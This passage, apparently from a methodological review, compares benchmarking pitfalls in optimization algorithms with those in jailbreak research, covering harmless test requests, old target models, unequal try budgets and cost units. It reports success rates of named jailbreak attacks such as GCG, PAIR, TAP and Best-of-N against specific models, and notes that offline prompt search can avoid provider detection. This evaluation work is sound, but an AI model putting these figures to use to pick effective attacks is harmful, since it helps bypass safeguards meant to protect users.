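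His results for the Rastrigin function, which has many local minima, show how much the move can change a comparison:

| Algorithm | Error, minimum at center | Error, minimum moved |
|---|---|---|
| Runge Kutta optimizer | 0.00000001 | 29.9 |
| L-SHADE | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Artificial bee colony | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Satin bowerbird optimizer | 36.6 | 51.6 |
| Differential evolution | 398 | 398 |

With the minimum at the center, the Runge Kutta optimizer from 2021 solves the problem almost perfectly and looks far better than the other methods. After the minimum is moved, its error is nearly three times that of L-SHADE, an established variant of differential evolution, and about the same as that of the artificial bee colony. The function whose minimum lies far from the center serves as a check. On that function, the Runge Kutta optimizer is already much worse than L-SHADE before the move, with an error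 of about 4,200 compared with 164, and the move raises its error by only 17%.

Of the 90 algorithms, 47 had a ratio above 10, and 37 of those had a ratio above 1,000. The earliest that failed dates from 2012, and most of the algorithms from the years just before the test failed too. The results for some familiar algorithms were as follows:

| Algorithm | Ratio | Center bias |
|---|---|---|
| Grey wolf | 889,000 | Yes |
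| Harris hawks | 162,000 | Yes |
| Whale | 1,870 | Yes |
| Salp swarm | 22.8 | Yes |
| Bat | 1.44 | No |
| Antlion | 1.44 | No |
| Firefly | 1.18 | No |
| Cuckoo search | 1.10 | No |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.02 | No |
| Harmony search | 1.00 | No |
| Particle swarm | 0.97 | No |
| Moth-flame | 0.17 | No |

The size of a large ratio means little, because Kůdela counted every error below 0.00000001 as 0.00000001. The Runge Kutta optimizer's ratio on the Rastrigin function is about 3 billion, but with a limit of 0.0001 it would have been about 300,000. Ratios can also vary widely for reasons other than center bias. For example, a memetic algorithm from 1989 did about 600 times better after the move. The five algorithms with ratios between 10 and 25, including the salp swarm, are therefore weaker cases than the grey wolf optimizer.

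The results also apply to the code that Kůdela ran, which may differ from what the original papers describe. *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that implementations of seemingly the same algorithm can perform very differently.

Center bias is a separate fault from copying older methods. Of the six animal-inspired algorithms that Camacho-Villalón and colleagues traced to older methods, the grey wolf and whale algorithms failed Kůdela's test for center bias and the other four passed. Kůdela still advises against several algorithms that passed, including harmony search and cuckoo search, because they are near copies of older ones. Center bias also occurs in algorithms without metaphors, such as the Runge Kutta optimizer, whose developers presented it as a metaphor-free alternative and criticized other methods for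 biased testing on easy problems.

Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, found that center bias can reverse a ranking. The study compared 11 solvers on functions with 30 variables and allowed 1,200 evaluations per run, a realistic number when each evaluation requires a building simulation. On the original functions, the Harris hawks optimizer came first, with an average rank of 1.6. Ambrosini then shifted the functions by random amounts and rotated them, so solvers could no longer improve one variable at a time. On the changed functions, Harris hawks came last every time. Its median error on the Rastrigin function rose from 10.5 to 339.

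This experiment can't separate the effect of moving the functions from that of rotating them. Ambrosini also developed some of the competing solvers, but that hardly explains why one algorithm ranked first on one version of the functions and last on the other. Harris hawks also did poorly on a ten-city routing problem like the delivery van's, where it was the only solver that did significantly worse than the best one.

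*Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark* (2026) cautions against generalizing from results on test functions to all optimization problems. The biased algorithms could also do well on real problems, which sometimes have their best solution near the center, perhaps because an engineer chose the range around a good first guess. This is a weak defense of the algorithms, because anyone who suspects it can check the center directly with one function evaluation.

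### Requests that succeed without an attack

In jailbreak research, each test problem combines a request with a target model, and either can distort a comparison of methods. A request distorts it if the model would answer that request without any attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues found many such requests in a set of 160. Junjie Chu and colleagues had written the set to compare 17 jailbreak attacks, with ten requests for each of 16 kinds of behavior that large AI companies' usage policies forbid. When they sent the requests unchanged and sampled one response to each, 31% of Llama 2's responses and 52% of Vicuna's counted as successes by their judge's standard. For some categories, including adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%.

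Such high rates could mean that the models are very unsafe or that many of the requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that the adult-content category included questions about using dating apps and how adult websites charge customers. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

They examined the ten requests about political activities in more detail, using the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time of the study. It prohibited, among other things, campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and clearly be harmless for two. Many of the requests only ask whether the model *can* help with something and don't name a candidate, campaign or audience. A model that replies "yes" and asks for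 details has not yet done anything the policy forbids. In the sample responses from Chu and colleagues, Llama 3 refused the one request they judged a clear violation.

These problems undermine a prominent finding of the original study. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on political requests succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate for any category, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibits such uses. If most of the ten requests don't clearly ask for anything prohibited, the high rate is weak evidence of whether the models follow the policy.

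Chouldechova and colleagues classified only one category in full, and others might draw the line between borderline and harmless differently, so their audit doesn't show how many of the 160 requests are harmless. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 2 often refuses even harmless requests on sensitive topics. Yet it answers 31% of supposedly harmful requests, which suggests that a substantial number of them are harmless, or at least not clearly harmful.

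Easy requests can also distort the ranking of attacks. Suppose a model answers 50 of 160 requests without an attack. Attack A succeeds on 44 of the other 110, and attack B on 22. If both also succeed on the 50 easy ones, their attack success rates (ASRs) are 59% and 45%. A is twice as effective on the requests that need an attack, but its ASR is only about 1.3 times as high. If A disguises its requests so heavily that the model misunderstands 25 of the easy ones, its ASR falls to 43%, and B appears better.

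Easy requests therefore favor attacks that barely change the wording, much as centered functions favor algorithms that stay near the center. A method that left all 160 requests unchanged would still have an ASR of 31% against Llama 2.

### Reused requests and old target models

Even a carefully checked request set becomes less informative as researchers keep using it. If they adjust an attack until it works well on 100 requests and then report its success on the same 100, the result partly reflects how well they fitted the attack to those requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that papers use the term ASR both for success on requests used to develop the attack and for success on new ones. HarmBench provides separate requests for development, but this only helps if researchers don't also use the test requests to adjust their attacks.

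Model developers can also add public requests to their training data. A newer model may then refuse those requests without being any safer on similar ones, and attacks tested on the public requests will look weaker than they are. Testing on a second set of requests doesn't fully solve the problem, because the popular sets overlap.

Old target models cause similar problems. Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023, are convenient because anyone can run them and inspect their parameters, which gradient-guided attacks require. Using them also lets researchers compare their results with older papers. But Vicuna's safeguards are so weak that success against it proves little. Llama 2 is unusually quick to refuse, and Beyer and colleagues found that GCG's success against it depends heavily on a small formatting detail. An attack tuned to one of these models may depend on peculiarities that newer models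 don't share.

Researchers have also been slow to switch to newer commercial models as targets. For 29 of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues picked the newest GPT model in the original paper's main results table. Fourteen of the attacks come from papers dated July to December 2025. For 13 of those, the newest GPT model in the table was GPT-4 (2023) or GPT-4o (2024).

### Published success rates and newer models

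Fang and colleagues first checked whether their versions of the 30 attacks reproduced the published success rates. They used the same requests, target model and settings as the original papers wherever possible. They had the original code for 22 attacks and worked from the papers alone for the other eight. On average, the new rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, partly because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. The average absolute difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

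The procedure also favored agreement with the published rates. An AI agent looked for mistakes and revised the code when a reimplementation fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, but not when the rate came out too high. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, revision reduced the average gap from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Even so, the results suggest that researchers can usually repeat published rates under similar conditions. But a poor test can also give repeatable results, as with the Runge Kutta optimizer's near-perfect results on centered functions.

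The same attacks often had very different success rates against other target models. TAP succeeded on 86% of requests when Fang and colleagues repeated its original test on GPT-4o, but never succeeded against GPT-5.1. The 30 attacks averaged 29.5% against GPT-5.1, ranging from 0% for six of them to 94% for the most successful. Every attack succeeded on at least half of the requests against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a researcher who tested only on that model would have considered all 30 effective.

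The target model also affects which search method looks best. Feedback-driven search beat independent sampling on GPT-4 (71.5% to 45.0%) but did worse on GPT-5.1 (26.8% to 50.9%). In slides for the machine learning conference ICML, Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only when a model's refusals give useful information about how close an attempt came to succeeding. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

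Each group has so few attacks that one method can change the average considerably. Two of the five sampling attacks are variants of the same method, and they succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests against GPT-5.1. Without them, the average for sampling drops to about 23.5%, slightly below feedback-driven search. If the two variants count as one attack, the average is about 41%, and sampling stays ahead. The attacks also ran with the settings from their original papers, so they had unequal budgets. The results are therefore strong evidence that an individual attack's success depends on the target model, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5.1 is generally more vulnerable to sampling.

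### Flaws in a method and weaknesses in a model

The analogy with center bias works best for harmless requests, where an attack gets credit for an answer the model would have given anyway. An algorithm that drifts to the center gets similar credit when a test function has its minimum at zero, and neither success has any value outside the test.

Kůdela's test moves a function without changing its shape, so a large increase in error points to a flaw in the algorithm. Changing the target model changes the problem itself, because the new model has different training and safeguards. When an attack works on GPT-4o and fails on GPT-5.1, OpenAI may have repaired the weakness that the attack exploited. A closer equivalent of Kůdela's test would keep the target model and replace the requests with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If an attack does much worse on the new requests, its developers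 probably fitted it to the old ones.

An attack that works on only one model can also be useful in a way that a center-biased optimizer cannot. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with openly available parameters, the 30 attacks succeeded on 9% of requests on average, and half never succeeded, but one succeeded on 82% and another on 51%. Anyone who deploys this model needs to know about both attacks, whether or not they work on other models. Results from one model are enough to show that a weakness exists, but showing that one attack is generally better than another requires results from several current models, because an attack's advantage on one model may disappear or reverse on another.

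## How attempts and computing budgets change the ranking

Even with good test problems, a comparison is unfair if one method gets more chances than the other. Optimization researchers try to prevent this by giving every method the same budget, or limit on resources. Jailbreak papers have often compared success rates measured under very different budgets, in one case hundreds of responses against one.

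### Counting effort in optimization

Optimization researchers usually measure effort in function evaluations. According to *How Does the Number of Objective Function Evaluations Impact Our Understanding* (2021), comparing metaheuristics at equal numbers of evaluations has become standard practice. Hansen and colleagues prefer this count to running time, which also depends on the machine and the code. The count excludes the work an algorithm does between evaluations, such as the antlion optimizer's simulated random walks. This work hardly matters when each evaluation is a long building simulation. But adding up the length of the van's route takes almost no time, so an algorithm that evaluates fewer routes could still be slower. Hansen and colleagues say researchers can usually adjust their results for such cases afterwards.

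Running times are comparable only on equal machines. *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action* (Aranha, Camacho Villalón and colleagues, 2021) criticizes papers that compare a new metaphor-named algorithm run on a recent computer with methods run on older computers. If both algorithms stop after an hour, the new one may have examined several times as many candidates, and its lead may come from the hardware.

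Running the old algorithm on the new machine would solve the problem, but its code is often unavailable. Arza, Ceberio and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines*, propose adjusting the new algorithm's time instead. If the old algorithm ran for time *t*<sub>1</sub> on a machine with speed score *s*<sub>1</sub>, the new one, on a machine with score *s*<sub>2</sub>, may run for

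$$t_2 = \gamma\, t_1\, \frac{3223 - s_2}{3223 - s_1}$$

The scores come from a public processor test. If the old machine scores 1,200 and the new one 2,200, 100 seconds on the old machine correspond to about 51 on the new one when γ is 1. Setting γ below 1 shortens the time further as a precaution, because too much time could make the new algorithm falsely appear better, while too little can only hide a real advantage. Arza and colleagues fitted the formula to eight machines, and it can't apply to much faster ones because it gives a negative time for scores above 3,223.

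Once the unit is settled, researchers can fix the budget and compare the solutions, or fix a target value and compare the effort needed to reach it. Optimization competitions typically work in one of these two ways, as Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska (2023) note in *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter*. Hansen and colleagues prefer a fixed target because it measures how much faster one algorithm is than another. An algorithm that reaches the same target with a seventh of the evaluations is seven times as fast, whereas knowing that it ends with half the error doesn't tell researchers how much harder the smaller error was to reach.

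Some runs never reach the target. Hansen and colleagues deal with this by imagining that the algorithm restarts after every failure, which makes the average cost of a success

$$\text{average runtime} = \frac{\text{evaluations in all runs}}{\text{number of successful runs}}$$

Suppose 5 of 15 runs succeed after 1,000 evaluations each, and the other 10 stop without succeeding after 3,000 each. The average number of evaluations per success is then 35,000/5, or 7,000. Averaging only the successful runs would give 1,000.

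Hansen and colleagues also plot the share of problems an algorithm solves within each budget. A single success rate is one point on such a curve. If the curves of two algorithms cross, the better choice depends on the user's computing budget.

### The chance of at least one success

Curves of this kind can cross for jailbreak attacks too. Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and that no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *K* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

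$$P_K = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

Consider an attack A that succeeds on any request with probability 0.2 per try, and an attack B that always succeeds on 60% of requests and never on the rest. Their expected success rates are as follows:

| Tries per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| Attack B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

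Attack A trails attack B by 40 points with one try but leads by 7 with five. B is the better choice for someone who can try only once, and A is better for someone who can try five or more times. A paper that reported only one column of this table would make one of the attacks look better in general.

The formula applies to one request at a time. If requests differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula gives too high a result for any *K* above 1. For example, Attack B's average success rate is 60% after one try and still 60% after five, but setting *p* to 0.6 predicts 99% after five.

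Tries at a single request may also depend on each other. If the target model always gives the same response to the same prompt, repeating the prompt adds nothing. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts based on earlier responses, so later tries may be more likely to succeed than the first, or the search may get stuck. A provider may also suspend an account after a series of suspicious requests. The formula suits Best-of-N better, because its random variations don't depend on earlier responses.

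More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 tries each.

### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues analyze a published comparison in which two attacks got very different numbers of tries. Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that changes the target model's sampling settings instead of the prompt. They reported a success rate of 89% for this attack against the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG.

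For each request, the new attack collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge assessed only that response. GCG searched for 500 steps, and the target model then produced one response. The new attack's 89% success rate is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 31% is based on one try per request. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time.

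Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting to separate the effect of the settings from that of the number of responses. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which 49 tries can turn into a probable success.

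The average one-try rate can stay the same while the best-of-49 rate rises steeply. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If each of the 100 requests succeeds on 20% of tries, the one-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these figures cannot show which attack is better, but they don't claim that GCG is. For a fairer comparison, they suggest counting GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked. This would equalize the number of responses but not the computation, because GCG also scores hundreds of trial prompts at every step. Their analysis also implies that an attack with many tries has to beat resampling the unchanged request.

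### Predicting success over many tries

Trying every request 1,000 times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore predict the result from a smaller number of tries. They treat the tries as independent but let the chance of success differ between requests. To describe how it varies, they use a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Let ASR@B be the attack success rate when each request may use at most *B* target calls. For large *B*, the share of requests on which the attack still fails is approximately

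$$1 - \mathrm{ASR@}B \approx c\,B^{-\alpha}$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so additional tries help slowly. With α = 0.4, ten times as many tries reduce the share of failures to about 40% of its previous value. An attack that still fails on 40% of requests after 100 tries would fail on about 16% after 1,000. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

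They tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler approach, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for *K* tries, had an average error of 12.04 points, and none of its predictions was too high. If a request has no successes in the first 100 tries, this approach predicts a zero chance of success for any number of tries. But a request with a true chance of 0.5% per try has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

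The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of tries here. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation of the prompt did worse on one try than an attack that uses a specially trained attacker model, but it was ahead after 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other attack.

The fitted curve is valid only for one combination of attack, target model, judge and request set, and researchers disagree about its shape. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes a success rate that at first follows a power law, like the formula above, then switches to a faster, exponential approach to 100% after many tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the first part follows a clean power law and finds that the limited size of the request sets could explain the later change. This is plausible because a finite set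 has a hardest request. Once only that request is left, the expected share of failures shrinks by the same factor with every further try, so it declines exponentially. The dispute matters most for predictions far beyond the number of tries anyone has run.

### Eleven attacks with equal numbers of target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) compares 11 black-box attacks, allowing each up to 100 calls to the target model per request. It measures the budget in calls because every black-box attack has to call the target, providers limit access and may suspend accounts, and anyone can count calls even when a company keeps its model's size secret.

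Refusals, blocked responses and responses from an attack's warm-up phase all count as calls, and several responses returned together count separately. The researchers record calls to the attacker model separately. An attack stops at the first response that the judge considers a success. For *n* requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(B)$$

where *s*<sub>i</sub>(*B*) is 1 if any of the first *B* responses to request *i* counts as a success, and 0 otherwise. Plotting ASR@B for every *B* from 1 to 100 gives the jailbreak version of the curves that Hansen and colleagues use.

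The 11 attacks include three sets of hand-written templates, Best-of-N, and seven attacks that use an attacker model. He and colleagues ran them on 200 HarmBench requests and the 100 JailbreakBench requests against five target models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two of GPT-OSS, and GPT-4o. The seven attacks all used the same small open attacker model, and Llama Guard 4 scored every response.

Against the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. The average results over all five target models on JailbreakBench show several more changes of order:

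| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 54.4% | 60.6% |
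| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 33.2% | 39.8% |

PAIR ranks last of the eight at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. ReNeLLM, which uses an attacker model to rewrite requests, leads at every budget. The Best-of-N figures also show how much the chance of success varies between requests and target models. If every try had the same 9.2% chance, the attack would reach 62% after ten calls and almost 100% after 100, instead of 38.4% and 78.6%.

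With very few calls, one set of eight templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of HarmBench requests, more than any other attack except ReNeLLM achieved with 100 calls. He et al. conclude that a more complex algorithm isn't necessarily more effective when every attack has equal access to the target model.

On this target model, the evidence that TAP loses its lead is stronger than the evidence that Best-of-N overtakes it. If one treats the results as separate samples, TAP's 17-point lead at 5 calls has a margin of error of about 9.6 points, and Best-of-N's 4.5-point lead at 100 calls has a margin of 4.7. A paired analysis might narrow both margins, since the requests were the same. The order at 100 calls also depends on the target. On HarmBench, Best-of-N beat TAP 92.0% to 58.0% against GPT-OSS-20B but lost 54.5% to 85.0% against GPT-4o.

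He and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the requests, and found that the broad shapes of the curves were stable. They acknowledge that this doesn't cover the variation from running an attack again, but their tables suggest how large it might be. They repeated the study with a different attacker model, and say that attacks that don't use an attacker model have identical results in both versions. Yet Best-of-N, which doesn't use one, has a success rate of 92.0% against GPT-OSS-20B on HarmBench in one version and 85.5% in the other. If these figures come from separate runs, chance alone can change a result by more than 6 percentage points. The choice of attacker model can matter even more, as AutoDAN's HarmBench average rose from 27.7% to 49.0% with the second one.

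Attacks that make the same number of target calls can still differ greatly in how much work the attacker does. To reach a 60% success rate on JailbreakBench against the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM needed one target call per request and an average of 17.46 attacker-model calls, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and an average of 7.14 attacker-model calls. ReNeLLM also runs a separate model to screen its prompts, and neither count includes that work. He et al. list further omissions, including the length and price of calls, the human effort of writing templates, and multi-turn attacks.

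They also introduce an attack of their own, but its results don't belong in the ranking above because it had 20 target calls instead of 100 and a different judge, GPT-4o. A change of judge alone can reverse a ranking. They reran four older attacks under these conditions, and Best-of-N succeeded on 36% of JailbreakBench requests against GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 74% in the main study. The figures don't separate the effect of the smaller budget from that of the judge. All five attacks in this test had the same limit on target calls, but He and colleagues designed theirs after seeing how the others performed on the same 100 requests, which may favor it.

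### Counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, published in June 2026, argue for counting computation instead, because the cost of a single step can differ by orders of magnitude between attacks. They take the idea from classical computer security, which measures a system's strength by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it. Their unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication. A model with *N* parameters that processes *L* tokens, the words and word pieces that it reads and writes, performs about

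$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 trillion operations to write a response of 250 tokens. By the formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues use for GCG, one step of its search against such a model takes about 210 trillion more, because it tests 128 trial prompts and also calculates gradients. This count does not depend on the type of computer, and researchers can convert it into energy, time or money for particular equipment.

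The total also includes the judge, which checks the response at every step. In this study the judge has 8 billion parameters and typically reads about 2,000 tokens, which takes about 32 trillion operations. For an attack that only inserts a request into a template, the judge accounts for almost 90% of the computation. A GCG step takes about seven times as much computation as a template step when the judge is included, and more than 50 times as much when it isn't. A real attacker who can recognize a useful answer doesn't need a judge, so for that attacker templates have a larger computational advantage over GCG than the study suggests.

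Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR and a template attack for up to ten steps per request on open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows some of their HarmBench results. Each cell gives the success rate after ten steps, then the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, that the attack took to reach 50% success.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
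| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99%, 20 | 99%, 16 | 99%, 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73%, 400 | 97%, 39 | 94%, 23 |
| Tulu 3, before assistant training | 100%, 59 | 100%, 11 | 100%, 9 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 52%, 521 | 75%, 80 | 67%, 41 |

On the untrained Tulu 3 model, all three attacks had a perfect success rate, but GCG needed more than six times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%. After preference training, PAIR had the highest success rate at ten steps, but the templates needed the least computation to reach 50%, about half as much as PAIR.

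The unit has a drawback for comparing target models. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, which Ehghaghi and colleagues take as a sign of greater resistance. Some of that increase comes from the model's size, because by their formula one GCG step takes about five times as much computation on the larger model, even if its safeguards are no better. GCG's success rate, which was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one, is clearer evidence of greater resistance.

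*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compares attacks by the computation they use. It covers four kinds: optimization, revision by an attacker model, sampling and genetic search. Prompting attacks tended to achieve more than optimization attacks with the same computation, which agrees with the large amount of computation GCG needed in the other study. Wang and colleagues fitted curves that rise quickly and then level off below a maximum. The most efficient attack at a small budget can have a lower maximum than a slower one, so a single measure of efficiency can't replace the whole curve.

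### What each unit of cost measures

Each unit answers a different question about an attack and leaves out part of its cost:

| Unit | Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | How many responses does the attacker need from the target model? | Work on the attacker's own computers |
| Attacker-model calls | How often must the attacker's own model write or revise a prompt? | The size of that model and the length of each call |
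| Floating-point operations | How much computation does the whole attack take? | Limits on access and the question of who pays |
| Running time | How long does the attack take on particular equipment? | Differences between machines |

Target calls are the most useful unit for a company that monitors its chatbot for abuse, because each call is a chance to detect the attack. A count of operations is less useful to the company, and outsiders can't calculate it exactly without knowing the model's size. Someone who attacks an open model on their own computer faces no cap on calls and is limited mainly by computing power.

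Target calls and operations can give very different measures of an attack that searches on one model and then uses the finished prompt on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG prompts on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, where the prompts succeeded on 15% of requests. Someone using this method could do nearly all the work before contacting the target. Counting target calls would make the attack look almost effortless, while counting operations would include the search but not show that the target's provider had little chance to notice it.

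Converting calls into money would give each attack a single cost, but the ranking would depend on prices. In the comparison at a 60% success rate, ReNeLLM averaged one target call and 17.46 attacker-model calls per request. PAIR makes one attacker-model call for each target call, so it averaged about 7.14 of each. Leaving aside ReNeLLM's screening model, ReNeLLM is cheaper if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker-model call. Otherwise, PAIR is cheaper. He et al. avoid choosing a price by ranking one attack above another when it needs fewer calls of at least one kind and no more of the other. By that test, neither attack beats the other.

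The units in the table don't count the work people did to find the hand-written templates, so the set that succeeded on 90.7% of requests appears to take little effort, with at most eight calls to the target model per request and none to an attacker model.

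## Whether new methods beat simple baselines

Even with a fair budget and good test problems, a new method can win only because the baseline was weak. Suppose a new attack succeeds on 60% of requests and an older attack on 40%. The lead means little if another recent attack reaches 65%, if the older one reaches 58% with better settings, or if sending the unchanged request the same number of times reaches 59%. A comparison is therefore unfair if the baseline is outdated, if the authors tuned only their own method, or if they left out the simplest alternative.

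### Outdated opponents in optimization

In their open letter, Aranha and colleagues complain that authors often compare a new metaphor-named algorithm with other versions of itself, or with old algorithms far behind the current best. In *Since CEC 2005 competition on real-parameter optimisation* (2017), García-Martínez, Gutiérrez and colleagues looked for this fault in a leading journal. They tested five algorithms that the journal had published between 2009 and 2011 against IPOP-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that had won a major competition in 2005. Three of the five were variants of differential evolution (SADE, JADE and DEGL), and two were variants of particle swarm optimization (Frank-PSO and OLPSO).

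The test used the competition's 25 functions with 10, 30 and 50 variables. For each pair of algorithms, García-Martínez and colleagues ranked the functions by how much the two results differed, then added up the ranks of the functions on which each algorithm did better. The ranks from 1 to 25 add up to 325, so a result of 325 to 0 means that one algorithm won on every function. In the table, the first number belongs to IPOP-CMA-ES:

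| Opponent | 10 variables | 30 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 263 to 37 | 217 to 83 | 205 to 120 |
| JADE | 298 to 27 | 216.5 to 108.5 | 217 to 108 |
| DEGL | 325 to 0 | 277 to 48 | 276 to 49 |
| Frank-PSO | 278 to 22 | 286.5 to 38.5 | 276 to 24 |
| OLPSO | 310 to 15 | 325 to 0 | 281 to 44 |

IPOP-CMA-ES had the higher total in all 15 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 11 of them. The exceptions were the comparisons with SADE and JADE at 30 and 50 variables.

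From 2005 onward, papers compared their new algorithms with seven others on average, mostly from the same family. Only two of the papers that García-Martínez and colleagues traced included IPOP-CMA-ES in the comparison. A 2015 paper added a new crossover rule to five variants of differential evolution. Each new version beat its original, but none clearly beat IPOP-CMA-ES, which was ten years old by then.

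Five algorithms are a small sample, and the functions may favor IPOP-CMA-ES, since it won the competition that used them. The DEGL paper did compare DEGL with IPOP-CMA-ES on other functions, and its result contradicts the one in the table. The study is therefore better evidence that authors skipped an important comparison than that the field made no progress.

García-Martínez and colleagues also describe a case of real progress. JADE adjusts two of its own settings during a run according to what has worked so far. SHADE (2013) improved this adjustment, and L-SHADE (2014) also shrinks the population as the search goes on. Each paper compared its algorithm with other advanced algorithms, including the previous version. L-SHADE won the 2014 competition, and modified versions of it won the next two. García-Martínez and colleagues still wanted to see it tested against strong algorithms from other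 families.

### A benchmark of 294 implementations

Vermetten and colleagues ran a far larger comparison of 294 implementations, 12 of them established baselines and 282 from four public code libraries. The libraries consist largely of metaphor-named algorithms but also include standard ones, such as differential evolution. The tests used BBOB, a standard suite of 24 functions, with 2, 5, 10 and 20 variables. They did more than 1.4 million runs, each limited to 10,000 function evaluations per variable. The main score depends on how close an algorithm is to the best solution throughout the run, so it rewards fast progress as well as a good final result.

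The overall winner was BIPOP-CMA-ES, a 2009 successor to IPOP-CMA-ES. Several other established methods also finished near the top, but so did some implementations from the libraries. Many others did worse than random search. On one function, random search clearly beat more than 30% of the implementations. A few lost to it on every two-variable function, and Vermetten and colleagues suspect that the code for these doesn't work properly. They point out that someone could make random search look like a strong optimizer by comparing it only with these implementations.

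An algorithm with a mediocre average rank can also be useful on particular functions. One established method, multi-BFGS, was among the top three in 26 of the 96 combinations of function and number of variables, but ranked only 14th on average. Vermetten and colleagues therefore also measured how much each algorithm would improve the combined results of the established methods if one always picked the best algorithm for each function. One library algorithm reached the top three on only one function with 20 variables, but improved the combined results a lot. Cuckoo search performed especially well in the benchmark, although Camacho-Villalón and colleagues had shown that it contains no new ideas.

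All 294 implementations ran with their default settings because tuning them would have taken too much computation. The results therefore apply to the code as downloaded and don't show how well each algorithm could do. Even L-SHADE, which has a detailed published description, behaved differently in two libraries. One version did better with small budgets, and the other with large budgets and many variables.

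### Races and controlled experiments

Long before most of the metaphor-named algorithms appeared, Hooker (1995) pointed out in *Testing Heuristics* that the problem of tuning has no simple solution. Developers can see how a new algorithm performs on the usual test problems while they choose its settings, and they naturally choose settings that do well. They could tune the competing algorithm too, but it is unclear how much work on someone else's code would match the work they put into their own. Older methods can also have the advantage, since some commercial programs have been refined for decades and a promising new idea may lose to them simply because its code is new.

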